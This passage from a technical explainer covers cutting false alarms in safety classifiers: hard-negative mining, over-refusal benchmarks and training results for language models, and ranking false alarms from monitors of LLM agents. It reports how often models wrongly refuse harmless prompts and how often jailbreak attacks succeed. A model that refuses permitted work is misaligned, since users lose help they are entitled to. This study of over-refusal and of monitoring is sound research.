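The 207 successful steps that the robot's detector would interrupt are hard negatives, and developers can train the detector on them once someone has confirmed that nothing went wrong. Collecting such cases is called hard-negative mining. It starts from the classifier's errors, so developers don't need to know in advance which feature caused them. Developers who edit examples instead have to choose what to change, and may choose badly.

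### The mining loop

Mining requires a set of recorded failures and a large pool of cases that are probably safe, such as routine trips or everyday requests. The procedure is a loop:

1. Train the classifier on the failures and the safe examples collected so far.
2. Score every case in the pool.
3. Pick out the cases that the classifier flags or nearly flags.
4. Check the label of each one, and move any unsafe ones to the failures.
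5. Add the confirmed safe cases to the training set.
6. Retrain, then measure both error rates on cases kept out of training.
7. Repeat from step 2 until the false-alarm rate at a fixed miss rate stops falling.

Suppose a human driver has steered the delivery robot on 10,000 dry trips, 20 of them past a red cart. A random sample of 100 trips would probably contain none of the 20. A classifier that has learned the rule "wet or cart" flags exactly those 20, so the loop finds them all in its first round.

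The loop comes from object detection, the task of finding things such as cars or people in a photograph. A detector examines thousands of windows in each image, nearly all of which show background. In 2010, Felzenszwalb and colleagues trained a detector on a small working set of windows, repeatedly dropping background windows that it handled easily and adding ones that it mistook for objects. In 2016, Shrivastava and colleagues introduced online hard example mining, which selects examples within each training step and learns only from the image regions with the largest errors.

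### A few bad labels become many

In a photograph, a window that overlaps none of the labelled objects almost certainly shows background, so detection researchers could usually skip step 4. Skipping it is riskier with safety data. Suppose a pool of 10,000 presumed-safe cases contains 1% unsafe ones, and the classifier flags 90% of the unsafe cases and 5% of the safe ones. It then flags 90 unsafe cases and 495 safe ones. Of these 585 cases, 15.4% are unsafe, compared with 1% of the pool.

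If developers add all 585 to the training data as safe, they teach the classifier to let through 90 dangerous cases it had caught. The table compares this with other choices.

| Cases added as safe | Total | False alarms corrected | Unsafe cases with a "safe" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample from the pool | 585 | 29 | 6 (1%) |
| Everything flagged | 585 | 495 | 90 (15.4%) |
| Everything flagged, after a check that catches 90% of the unsafe cases | 504 | 495 | 9 (1.8%) |
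| Everything flagged by a later classifier with 1% false alarms | 189 | 99 | 90 (47.6%) |

In general, if a share p of the pool is unsafe and the classifier flags a share d of the unsafe cases and a share f of the safe ones, the unsafe share of the flagged cases is

p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f).

The dangerous share of what the loop finds rises as the false-alarm rate f falls, so checking matters more as mining succeeds. Once f has dropped from 5% to 1%, nearly half of the cases the loop finds in a fresh pool of the same kind are dangerous. If developers stopped checking because the first batch was mostly safe, they would do the most damage in later rounds.

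### Choosing by score, margin or direction

The simplest rule selects the presumed-safe cases with the highest danger scores. These are the worst mistakes if the labels are right, but they are also the cases most likely to be mislabeled. A margin rule instead selects cases whose score F(x) is within a distance m of the threshold θ (|F(x) − θ| < m). It also includes safe cases that the classifier narrowly classifies as safe, and the same rule can select questions to ask people.

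Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, give a reason to look near the threshold. They consider a filter that blocks a language model's output if its danger score is too high. If blocking never becomes less useful as the score rises, letting the output through never becomes more useful, and the two are equally useful at the threshold, then the better choice is least useful at the threshold. A small error in the score can also reverse the decision there. Ball and Haupt use this result to train the language model to produce outputs that score farther from the threshold, without moving the threshold itself.

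However, a margin rule can miss confident mistakes. A classifier that has learned to flag any scene with a wet floor or a cart may score a dry floor with a cart as high as a flooded corridor, so a search near the threshold would miss the dry floor.

Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, select prompts by their position in a model's internal representations. Their method, RASS, starts with a language model that writes harmful prompts and rewrites each one as five alarming but harmless prompts. Other models then remove any rewrites that are still harmful. As reference points, RASS uses 120 harmless prompts per language that several models refuse, along with a set of harmful prompts. It computes the direction from the harmful prompts to the refused harmless ones,

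v = average of g(h(x)) over refused harmless prompts − average of g(h(x)) over harmful prompts,

where h(x) is the model's representation of prompt x and g reduces it to the few dimensions in which the prompts vary most. Each candidate's score is the cosine of the angle between v and the line from the average harmful prompt to the candidate. RASS selects the candidates with the highest scores. This is cheap, because the model only has to read each prompt, whereas testing for refusal means generating a reply and having another model judge it.

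The cosine measures direction but not distance, so a harmless prompt that lies far past the refused ones in the same direction scores equally high, even if the model answers it readily. Still, the selection worked well for one family of models in English. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 refused 61.3% of the selected prompts, compared with 6.0% of the whole pool. Pan and colleagues had used LLaMA2 models to choose the reference prompts, which may have helped. Two models not used for that choice, Baichuan2 and ChatGLM3, refused only 1.6% and 4.3% of the selected prompts, up from 0.3% and 1.5%. In the six other languages, the refusal rate of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA2 rose by at most 6 percentage points.

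### Small gains from the selected prompts

Pan and colleagues also trained each model on the selected prompts to prefer GPT-4o's answer to its own, and compared this with training on random prompts from the same pool. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that the models refused.

| Model and test | Before | Random prompts | Selected prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, OR-Bench hard subset | 76.5% | 75.1% | 73.8% |
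| Qwen2.5, OR-Bench hard subset | 52.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% |
| LLaMA2, prompts selected by RASS | 32.6% | 32.3% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5, prompts selected by RASS | 25.4% | 24.7% | 23.9% |

Selection roughly doubled the improvement, but the improvement was tiny. On the hard subset, the advantage over random prompts is about 13 prompts in a thousand for either model, which could be chance. The effect may be small because the models already answered most of the training prompts. If LLaMA2 refused only a third of them, as it did in the test, two-thirds of the training pairs compared one answer with another and taught it little about refusal. Keeping only prompts the model refuses would avoid this. Pan and colleagues say their method preserves safety, but these results cover only harmless prompts, so they can't show whether the miss rate rose.

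### Prompts that at least one model refuses

*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) filters prompts by whether models refuse them. One language model writes a prompt that looks dangerous but is harmless, and a second judges whether it is unsafe. The program then sends the prompt to four other models and keeps it only if at least one refuses it and a final check, also by a language model, finds it harmless. Otherwise, the first model tries again, using the second model's comments to make the prompt look more dangerous.

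The writer therefore keeps pushing prompts closer to real harm, and the final check has to reject any that become harmful. People reviewed the roughly 1,100 test prompts, but the models alone judged the 15,000 training prompts. Even the human labels are conditional, since reviewers accepted prompts that a model could answer safely given enough context. The resulting test is hard, with eight models refusing an average of about 40% of its prompts, compared with 6% of a sample from OR-Bench.

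For training, the researchers paired each prompt with a reply that distinguishes its safe and unsafe readings, answers the safe one and warns about the other. They trained models on 12,000 general examples, either ordinary instructions or worked reasoning, with or without 1,300 of these pairs. The table gives the share of acceptable replies without and with the pairs.

| Model and general examples | Harmless: OR-Bench hard subset | Harmless: FalseReject test | Harmful: SORRY-Bench |
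|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 53.3% → 77.5% | 65.5% → 99.2% | 91.8% → 94.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, ordinary | 44.6% → 64.7% | 57.4% → 98.8% | 94.7% → 95.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | 97.8% → 99.9% | 96.7% → 100% | 44.4% → 96.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, reasoning | 98.3% → 100% | 97.3% → 100% | 32.9% → 97.8% |

Both kinds of error seem to fall at once, but the scoring exaggerates this because it accepts a careful partial answer to any prompt. The only other acceptable replies are full answers to harmless prompts and refusals of harmful ones. A model that gave a careful partial answer to everything would therefore score 100% in every column without being able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

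The reasoning models may have moved in that direction. The added examples contained no harmful requests, yet acceptable replies to harmful requests rose by 52 to 65 points. The models probably learned to answer anything alarming in the format of the training replies. That is reasonable when a request is ambiguous, but it isn't evidence of a sharper boundary.

Other tests partly ease the concern about misses. Attacks that supply the opening words of a compliant reply succeeded on 33.5% of 200 harmful prompts when Qwen2.5-7B was trained on ordinary examples alone, and on 27.5% when the pairs were added. Three other types of attack also succeeded slightly less often. On harmless prompts, the gains were larger on FalseReject's own test (34 and 41 points for the two ordinary models) than on OR-Bench (24 and 20 points), so part of the improvement depends on the test prompts resembling the training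 prompts.

### Actions that the system never tries

A reviewer can judge a prompt by reading it, but labeling a robot's action usually requires knowing what happened next. When the classifier vetoes an action, nobody finds out what would have happened, as with the delivery robot that stops at every cart.

Suppose a robot considers 1,000 actions, vetoes 200, and carries out the other 800, of which 792 turn out to be safe. Its log is consistent with any false-alarm rate from zero, if all 200 vetoed actions were dangerous, to about 20% (200 of 992 safe actions), if all 200 were safe. A longer log of the same kind would not narrow this range. Mining the log for safe examples doesn't help either, because it contains only actions that the classifier already allows.

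Supervised trials can supply the missing labels. The robot carries out some vetoed actions at low speed or with a person ready to stop it. If these actions are picked at random with a known probability, say 2%, each trial represents 50 vetoes, and developers can estimate the false-alarm rate. If even rare failures matter, developers need many trials. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the vetoed actions are dangerous, they need 299 trials without a failure, since 0.99^299 is about 0.05. An action that is safe at low speed may still be dangerous in normal use.

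Logged human overrides take less effort to collect, since the log already records what happens when a person overrules the veto and lets the robot continue. But people override a veto when they can see that the action is safe, so these records contain few of the doubtful cases near the boundary. One good outcome also doesn't prove that an action is safe, because it may have been luck.

### Searching a simulator for mistakes

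Simulation avoids both the danger and the bias if the simulator is accurate. In *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems*, Phan, Paoletti and colleagues (2018) trained small neural networks to predict whether a system such as a quadcopter could reach an unsafe state within a set time. A simulator or a model checker (a program that proves what a system can and cannot do) gives the true label b(s) for any state s, including one that the network flags. The label is 1 if the system can reach an unsafe state and 0 if it can't.

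After training, a search program called a falsifier looks for states where the network's output F(s) is furthest from the truth. It does this by minimising

o(s) = 1 / (8·(F(s) − b(s))²).

The search finds both misses and false alarms, but Phan and colleagues kept only the misses. They added these to the training data, retrained the network and repeated the search until it found no more misses.

They prove that this process eventually eliminates misses, under two assumptions. The network must classify every unsafe training state correctly, with false alarms no more common in training than on new states, and the falsifier must find a miss whenever one exists. The proof starts from a standard bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − η:

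test error ≤ training error + √[(D·(log(2m/D) + 1) − log(η/4)) / m].

Here m is the number of training states and D measures how complex a boundary the network can represent. Each error rate is the sum of the misses and false alarms. The classifier has no misses on the training states, and the false-alarm terms cancel, so the share of new states it misses is at most the square-root term. That term approaches zero as the falsifier adds training states.

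The guarantee has two limitations. The bound applies to states drawn at random from the same source as the test states, but the falsifier selects its states deliberately. A network that marks every state unsafe satisfies both assumptions, so the theorem does not rule out overbroad avoidance.

On three of the four systems that Phan and colleagues retrained this way, misses disappeared within 5 to 10 rounds and false alarms rose slightly. On a model of a car's powertrain, 150 rounds cut misses from 0.33% to 0.15% of all tested states and raised false alarms from 0.48% to 2.89%. In 10,000 states, that is 18 fewer misses and 241 more false alarms, or about 13 for each miss avoided. Lowering the threshold cut misses less, to 0.21%, but reduced accuracy by only 0.1 points, which implies about two extra false alarms for each miss avoided.

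To target false alarms, developers would instead add the safe states that the network flags to the training set. Phan and colleagues note that counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, an older method in program verification, also targets false alarms. It starts from a model that allows more behaviour than the real system and uses false alarms to narrow it. The convergence proof also works if false alarms and misses are swapped, but then a network that flags nothing satisfies the assumptions. Developers would therefore have to keep adding misses too, or reset the threshold after each round to hold the miss rate fixed.

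Labels also become harder to get. One simulated crash proves that a state is unsafe, but one safe run proves that a state is safe only if the system always behaves the same way. If its behavior can vary, a model checker has to rule out every path to failure. When the checker can't decide, Phan and colleagues planned to label the state unsafe, which is sensible when looking for missed failures. A developer looking for false alarms should leave such states out, because training on them as failures could expand the region the classifier flags without good reason.

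### Ranking the alarms of agent monitors

Some monitors examine a language-model agent's recorded actions and raise an alarm if the record looks unsafe. The outcome of those actions is often available, but reviewing every alarm takes time. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, collected 510 alarms from three monitors, of which 239 were false. The monitors' scores barely separated false alarms from real ones, so raising the threshold would not have solved the problem. The researchers instead trained a program to put likely false alarms at the top of the review queue.

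The program learns from 40 records per test setting that raised no alarm and that someone verified as safe, along with many unlabelled alarms. "Positive" in the method's name means safe. These safe examples have the same flaw as the robot's log, because they show only safe behaviour that the monitor already recognises. A program that only looked for alarms resembling them would tend to repeat the monitor's mistakes.

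To reduce this bias, a classifier first learns to tell alarms from the verified safe records, which reveals what the monitor reacts to. The program then shifts the representation h of each safe record to a point h̃ on this classifier's boundary and gives the record the score

s = (1 − λ)·f(h) + λ·f(h̃),

where f is the ranking function it is learning. The weight λ is between 0 and 1 and is larger when the record needs only a small shift. Training pushes alarms below these safe examples in the ranking, but pushes less hard on alarms that already look false. The program combines the rankings of three models trained this way into one and then adjusts the order using groups of similar records.

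The table compares the result with the monitors' scores, with a general language model asked to judge each record again, and with PULDA, which had the highest AUPRC of eight earlier methods of the same type. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is roughly the share of false alarms among the cases reviewed so far, averaged as a reviewer works down the queue. Each AUPRC value is an average over four combinations of monitor and dataset.

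| Ordering | AUPRC | False alarms in first 27 reviews (5%) | False alarms in first 104 reviews (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor's own score | 0.534 | 12.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 0.578 | 18.0 | 50.0 |
| PULDA | 0.592 | 17.0 | 53.3 |
| Yan and colleagues | 0.644 | 22.7 | 65.0 |

When limited to 27 reviews, the new method found 33.3% more false alarms than PULDA. On a larger collection of 4,054 alarms, it found 94 false alarms in the first 5%, while PULDA found 66.

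The ranking saves reviewers time but can't replace them. About 4 of the first 27 alarms were real, or 16%, almost the same contamination as in the worked example above. More than half of the alarms in the first 5% of the larger collection were real. Adding the top of the queue to the training data without review would therefore train the monitor to miss dangers.

Yan and colleagues left the monitors unchanged, so their results do not show how much retraining on confirmed false alarms would help. Even with the correction, the ranking may favour false alarms that resemble behaviour the monitor already accepts. If developers review only the top of the queue, the most unusual false alarms might never reach the training data.

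## Mixing in examples of permitted behaviour

Edited and mined examples are safe cases chosen because they resemble failures. A developer can also add permitted examples in bulk, such as routine trips or everyday requests, without selecting for that resemblance. This usually lowers the false-alarm rate. Ordinary safe examples do so mainly by changing the balance between the classes, which lowers all danger scores alike. Examples that contain an incidental feature also change how much weight the model gives that feature.

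### Nine safe examples for every failure

Bayes' rule gives the odds that a case x is unsafe:

P(unsafe | x) / P(safe | x) = [P(x | unsafe) / P(x | safe)] · [P(unsafe) / P(safe)].

The first factor compares how often cases like x occur among failures and among safe examples. The second is the ratio of failures to safe examples in the training data, which is 1 when there are equally many of each. Suppose we then add safe examples of the same kind as the existing ones until they outnumber failures nine to one. This does not change the first factor, but it reduces the second to 1/9, so the odds of "unsafe" also fall to a ninth. A case that scored 0.80 had odds of 4 to 1. Its new odds are 4 to 9, which is a score of 0.31.

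The calculation is the same whether or not the case is safe. A dangerous case that scored 0.80 also falls to 0.31, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 now lets it through. The developer could have got the same result without new data by raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9. The ranking of cases stays the same, so the false-alarm rate at a fixed miss rate also stays the same.

Examples that contain the incidental feature change the first factor. Suppose the delivery robot's camera is unreliable and reports water on 90% of failures and 10% of safe trips. A cart is in view at the same rates, independently of the water reports within each class. The table gives the danger scores from Bayes' rule, starting from 100 failures and 100 safe trips.

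| Training data | Water and cart | Water, no cart | Cart, no water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 failures, 100 safe trips | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The same and 800 ordinary safe trips | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The same and 800 safe trips past a cart | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The ordinary trips lower both doubtful scores to 0.10, so the classifier still can't distinguish a cart from a puddle. They include 80 trips past a cart, but carts remain as rare among safe trips as before. In the last row, a cart is in view on 810 of the 900 safe trips, the same share as among failures, so it no longer helps predict failure and only the water affects the score. This is a likely reason 248 matched examples prevented more false refusals than about 22,000 generic ones in Xue and colleagues' tests. However, the added trips still change the class balance. Every case with water now scores exactly 0.50, so the developer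 has to lower the threshold or reweight the data.

### What the weight in the loss does

Developers usually reweight with a loss that has one term for each class:

L = w · [average of −log p(x) over failures] + (1 − w) · [average of −log(1 − p(x)) over permitted examples],

where p(x) is the predicted probability that x is unsafe. Because each term is an average, the number of examples drops out, and the p(x) that minimises the loss has odds of

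[P(x | unsafe) / P(x | safe)] · w / (1 − w).

The weight w therefore has the same effect on the loss as the share of failures in the data. With w = 0.5 the two classes count equally, however many permitted examples there are, and w = 0.1 has the same effect as nine permitted examples per failure. Averaging the loss over the whole dataset sets w to the actual share of failures, so adding permitted examples lowers w.

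A sensible weight w depends on how common dangers are in use and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a share q of real cases is unsafe and a miss is c times as bad as a false alarm, a threshold of 0.5 minimizes expected loss when w / (1 − w) = c · q / (1 − q). With 1% of cases unsafe and misses 99 times as bad, w should be 0.5. A real network only approximates the probabilities behind this formula, so changing w may also affect what it learns, but it can't add information about carts that the examples lack.

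### Successes and failures in one reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers from demonstrations which reward the demonstrator was pursuing. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, extended a method that used only successes so that it could also use failed demonstrations. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as being close to a person, and the program describes behaviour by how often each feature k occurs on an average run, μ_k. It looks for behaviour that solves

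maximise H + Σ θ_k·z_k − (λ/2)·Σ θ_k²,
with μ_k = μ_k(successes) and μ_k − μ_k(failures) = z_k for every feature k.

H is the entropy, or randomness, of the robot's choices, and maximizing it avoids assumptions that the demonstrations don't support. The first condition makes the robot match the successes, and z_k is its distance from the failures on feature k. For a given distance, the best θ_k is z_k/λ, which turns the last two terms of the objective into Σ z_k²/(2λ). The objective therefore increases as the robot moves away from the failures, and increases more if λ is small. The failures add z_k/λ to the reward weight of feature k.

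The successful trips determine which features of a failure the delivery robot learns to avoid. Suppose each failed trip crossed three wet patches and passed one cart, while each successful trip crossed no wet patches and passed one cart. A robot that matches the successes crosses three fewer wet patches than in the failures and passes the same number of carts. The failures then add −3/λ to the weight for wet patches and nothing to the weight for carts. If the successful trips had avoided carts, the failures would also have added a penalty of −1/λ for carts.

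Shiarlis and colleagues tested this on a small grid where a robot had to reach a target without hitting a moving obstacle. In one version, the robot in the failed demonstrations hit the obstacle but also reached the target, so a program that avoided everything in them would have avoided the target too. Over 20 runs, the method that learned from both successes and failures still earned more of the true reward than the method that used only successes. In another version, the failed demonstrations only showed the robot hitting the obstacle. There, the method that used both kept its advantage even when the successes came from up to 2,000 starting positions and the failures from only five.

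They also used recordings of a telepresence robot. In 47 of them, an expert steered it politely around a person. In another 59, which were simulated, someone deliberately made it hit people, follow them or stop beside them. No true reward exists for politeness, so the researchers inferred one reward from each set of recordings and used the two as standards. Over six runs, the combined method did better by the polite standard and about equally well by the rude one.

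In all these tests the combined method had more data, because the older method couldn't use the failures. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, used less of each kind of feedback when they combined several. Their program learns a reward that ranks successful demonstrations above the system's own behaviour and failed ones below it. Across four simulated tasks, successes alone worked best in two, successes with pairwise preferences in one, and a mixture that included failures in one. They call the results noisy and found no clear best combination, so replacing successful demonstrations with failed ones doesn't always help.

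### Subtracting failures from a map of the task

Kalinowska, Prabhakar and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodic imitation*, combine the two kinds of demonstration by simple addition and subtraction. They describe a task by how much time a good run spends in each region of the state space, and represent this map by Fourier coefficients

φ_k = Σ w_j·c_kj,

where c_kj is coefficient k for demonstration j. The weight w_j is positive for a success and negative for a failure. A controller then moves the robot so that the time it spends in each region matches the map. Where successes and failures spend equal time, equal weights cancel and the region becomes neutral. Only regions that failures visit more than successes do end up below neutral, which is how the successes protect harmless ground.

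The researchers reused recordings of 24 people trying to swing up and balance a pole hinged to a simulated cart. For each person, the program learned from three of the best attempts in the last round and three failed attempts from the first. The resulting controller balanced the pole for longer than one that had learned only from successes (p = 4.9 × 10⁻⁷). The abstract describes this as a comparison with the same amount of positive demonstrations, but the successes-only example in the paper uses three recordings. If that was true for every person, the mixed controller had twice as much data.

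A simulated cleaning task gives a fairer comparison. A robot arm had to wipe a table without coming too close to an object. When it learned from two failures alone, the arm rarely hit the object but showed overbroad avoidance, leaving much of the table unwiped. With five successes alone, it sometimes collided with the object. With three successes and two failures, it had no collisions in ten runs and a median success rate of 100%. Adding three examples of permitted behaviour to the two failures was enough to restore coverage, though this was one task with few runs.

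### Leaving doubtful states unlabelled

Failed demonstrations are not always available. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, learn instead from paths that beat the expert, as CF-KKT does, but without treating the whole path as unsafe. They label every demonstrated state safe and begin by leaving the states on the robot's own paths unlabelled. The method repeats these steps:

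1. Train the robot for a while to earn as much reward as it can under the current constraint.
2. Run it from the same starting points as the demonstrations.
3. Keep only the paths that earn more than the matching demonstration.
4. For each state on these paths, compute the average distance to the k nearest demonstrated states, and label the state unsafe if the distance exceeds a threshold d_r.
5. From each path, add the one state closest to those already labelled unsafe, to bring the boundary nearer to the demonstrations.
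6. Train a network to separate the demonstrated states from the unsafe ones, including unsafe states saved in earlier rounds.
7. Save the new unsafe states.

A shortcut past an obstacle usually begins and ends in states that the expert also visited. Labelling the whole shortcut unsafe would give these states two opposite labels, and the classifier might then reject them. Steps 4 and 5 leave most of them out of the unsafe set. An older method, maximum-entropy constraint learning, has no such filter, and in one of the researchers' tests it marked some demonstrated states as unsafe.

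The protection covers only states near the demonstrations. A state far from all of them may be dangerous, or the expert may have had no reason to go there, and the distance rule treats both cases the same. If d_r is zero, nearly every unvisited state counts as unsafe. Peng and Billard concede that choosing d_r is difficult. For a simulated two-legged runner with 18 state variables, they guessed that about 80% of the states on unconstrained paths were unsafe and set d_r to match.

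The rule printed in step 3 is also a problem. It keeps a path if (1 − δ) times the path's reward is at least the demonstration's reward, where δ allows for an imperfect expert. This is stricter than a plain comparison when rewards are positive, but looser in the reaching tasks, where the reward is minus the path length. With δ = 0.03, as in one of these tasks, the rule would keep paths up to 3% longer than the demonstration, and such paths need not break any constraint.

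A robot arm had to learn hidden speed limits from 30 demonstrations. The method's average intersection over union was 0.87, compared with 0.77 for maximum-entropy constraint learning, and the resulting robots broke the limits on 3.5% and 28.1% of steps, respectively. Among tall cylinders in three dimensions, the learned region was much too large. The table compares two ways of controlling the arm.

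| Measure | Reinforcement learning | Steering rule |
|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe points marked unsafe | 94.2% | 99.9% |
| Marked points that are truly unsafe | 47.6% | 42.1% |
| Intersection over union | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Steps that broke the true constraint | 0.47% | 0.15% |

The learned region was about 2.0 to 2.4 times the size of the true one (the first row divided by the second). The violation rates look excellent partly because the robot avoided a lot of safe space, so the rates alone would not have revealed the problem.

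*Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024), an earlier version of the method by the same researchers, handled states that both the expert and the robot visit by lowering the threshold. The network first learned to tell demonstrated states from all the states on the robot's paths. If a share f of the safe states in the data comes from demonstrations, a perfectly safe state scores about f instead of 1, so the program calls a state safe when its score exceeds 0.5·f instead of 0.5. With f = 0.4, a safe state scores 0.4, which fails the usual threshold but passes the new one of 0.2. This correction works only if the expert and the robot visit safe states in similar proportions, an assumption the later version doesn't need.

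Saving unsafe states, which the researchers call memory replay, mainly prevents misses. Once the robot has learned to avoid an area, its new paths contain no examples from there, and the network may gradually start treating the area as safe again. Peng and Billard tested the earlier version with and without the saved states. Without them, the accuracy of the learned region kept fluctuating in a task with an irregular obstacle, but the saved states made little difference for a straight wall. The earlier version saved only the states with the strongest unsafe scores, partly to keep the region from growing too large. The later version saves every state it labels unsafe, so states labelled unsafe by mistake stay in the training data.

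### How many safety examples are too many

For language models, the question of balance first arose in the reverse case, when developers added refusals to ordinary training data. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, trained an early 7-billion-parameter model from Meta on 20,000 general instructions and between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, most of them refusals. Adding 100 safety examples (0.5% of the data) made harmful answers less common, and adding 500 to 1,000 (2.4% to 4.8%) reduced them substantially. With 2,000 (9.1%), the model gave overcautious answers to more than half of 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest.

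At that point the training data still had ten general instructions for every safety example, and the model still answered general requests normally. The false alarms came on prompts with words like "kill" or "shoot", which everyday instructions seldom contain. This is consistent with ordinary examples shifting the balance toward answering but doing little to show that an alarming word can be harmless. Bianchi and colleagues kept the general data fixed, so their results can't separate the effect of the share of safety examples from the effect of their number.

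The finding has since become a rule of thumb. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites it for the claim that about 5% refusals is often enough to make a model respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. Other recent work arrives at very different proportions. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, varied the share of general data from 10% to 60% in the safety training of a small Brazilian-Portuguese model. Over-refusal did not fall steadily as the share rose, and the trend changed at 40% to 50%. Their model had already trained on about 291,000 instructions before this stage, so it needed fewer examples of normal behaviour than a model that is trained on everything at once.

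When the permitted examples look alarming but are harmless, using equal numbers of these and safety examples seems to work reasonably well. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) compares 15 combinations of 1,000 to 1,400 safety examples and 600 to 1,400 examples against over-refusal, and finds the best balance with 1,200 of each. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests the same one-to-one ratio with harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into a harmful answer. The table gives the range of results before and after adding these prompts.

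| Model size | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless jailbreak-like prompts refused | Plain harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 2.1–3.1% → 5.1–7.9% | 74–84% → 30–51% | 32–36% → 14–17% |
| 3 billion parameters | 0.9–1.1% → 3.4–6.8% | 90–94% → 52–72% | 44–55% → 14–19% |

False refusals fell by far more percentage points than successful attacks rose, but attacks succeeded at least twice as often as before. Refusals of plain prompts fell by more than half, although none of the added examples were plain prompts, so part of the improvement may come from the change in the training data's balance. Adding the same number of plain harmless prompts to a third training set would have shown how much of the improvement came from that change.

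The effect of a ratio also depends on what the safety examples contain. Kim and Kim found that explanations without an apology still led to the fewest false refusals when they raised the number of harmful requests from 256 to as many as 2,048. *DataRx* (2026) reports tests of three chat models trained on school maths with varying amounts of safety data. More safety data generally meant fewer harmful answers and more over-refusal. But with examples from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, a larger share made the models less safe, possibly because of noisy labels. A small number of examples from Aegis, another dataset, sharply reduced successful attacks, but adding more sometimes increased them again.

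## Asking people about ambiguous cases

A person who looks at the delivery robot's records can probably tell at once that the red cart is harmless, so the robot doesn't have to drive anywhere to find out. But people's time is limited, so the robot should ask the questions whose answers remove the most doubt. Letting the learner choose which examples to have labelled is called active learning.

### Two questions about the cart

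Four rules fit the robot's records. The table shows how each would label the four kinds of trip.

| Trip | "wet" | "cart" | "wet or cart" | "wet and cart" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet, cart | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| Dry, no cart | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| Dry, cart | safe | unsafe | unsafe | safe |
| Wet, no cart | unsafe | safe | unsafe | safe |

Asking about the trips in the top two rows is pointless because all four rules agree on them. A question about a dry trip past a cart splits the rules into two pairs. If the person answers "safe", "wet" and "wet and cart" remain, and a question about a wet trip without a cart separates them. If the person answers "unsafe", the same second question separates "cart" from "wet or cart". Two answers are therefore always enough to single out one of the four rules. One answer can't guarantee this, because k yes-or-no answers can separate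 at most 2^k candidates.

If the version space is too large, even well-chosen questions can't narrow it quickly. When four features always changed together, the records leave 14 combinations of features unlabelled, so 2^14 (16,384) rules fit the records. An answer about one combination doesn't help label the others, so the robot would have to ask about all 14. If its designers assume that exactly one of the four features causes the failures, only four candidate rules remain, and two questions are enough. Most of that reduction comes from the assumption, and if it is wrong, the answers may lead to a wrong rule.

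Distances allow a similar saving. Suppose the robot can safely pass a person at 2 metres but not at 0.2 metres, and there is a single boundary between the two. Asking about the midpoint of the remaining gap each time locates the boundary to within about 1.4 centimetres after seven answers. It would take 127 evenly spaced questions to reach the same precision.

### Doubt, disagreement, novelty and consequences

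Real version spaces are too large to list, so programs need other ways to choose a question. Uncertainty sampling selects questions about the cases whose danger scores are closest to the threshold. It takes little compute, but like the margin rule in hard-negative mining, it misses mistakes with scores far from the threshold.

Another option is to train several classifiers on the same data and ask about the cases on which they disagree. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, measure the disagreement about a trajectory as

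J_u = average over steps and classifiers of KL( p_i ‖ p̄ ),

where p_i is the set of probabilities that classifier i gives for a step and p̄ is the average over all the classifiers. If two classifiers both give a danger score of 0.5, J_u is zero. If one gives 0.95 and the other 0.05, the average is still 0.5, but J_u is 0.49. Disagreement can therefore distinguish a case that the classifiers rate as a toss-up from one that the training data leave open. It fails when all the classifiers have learned the same wrong rule, because the program then sees nothing to ask about.

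Selecting cases by novelty avoids this problem because it doesn't use the classifiers' predictions. It selects cases unlike any that a person has labelled. This can waste questions on cases that are new but obvious.

A program can also choose questions by their effect on what the system will do. *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (Camilleri, Wagenmaker et al., 2022) studies how to find the best safe option in a list from noisy measurements of each option's value and safety. Its algorithm measures an option's safety less precisely if the option is clearly safe, clearly unsafe, or clearly worse than a safe alternative. Suppose an option breaks the safety limit by 0.05 and its value is 0.5 lower than a safe option's. The number of measurements needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of that difference, so proving the option unsafe would take about 100 times as many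 measurements as proving it inferior. The algorithm therefore rules it out by proving it inferior.

The delivery robot would likewise not ask about carts in a corridor it never needs to use. It would ask fewer questions now, but any false alarms there would go uncorrected and might cause needless stops if its route later included that corridor.

### Visiting disputed states safely

*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) combines disagreement with a strict safety guarantee. Between runs, the robot can ask whether any action, including one it did not take, would be safe in a state it has already seen. A robot that always stops in front of carts can therefore find out whether driving on would have been safe, which it can't learn from its own log.

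Their algorithm, SABRE, starts with a set of candidate safety rules. An action in a state is in dispute if two candidates that fit all the answers so far disagree about it. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Find the policies that every remaining candidate considers safe.
2. Using only those policies, train the robot to reach states where some action is in dispute.
3. Run the trained policy for a batch of episodes, and ask about the disputed actions in the states it visits.
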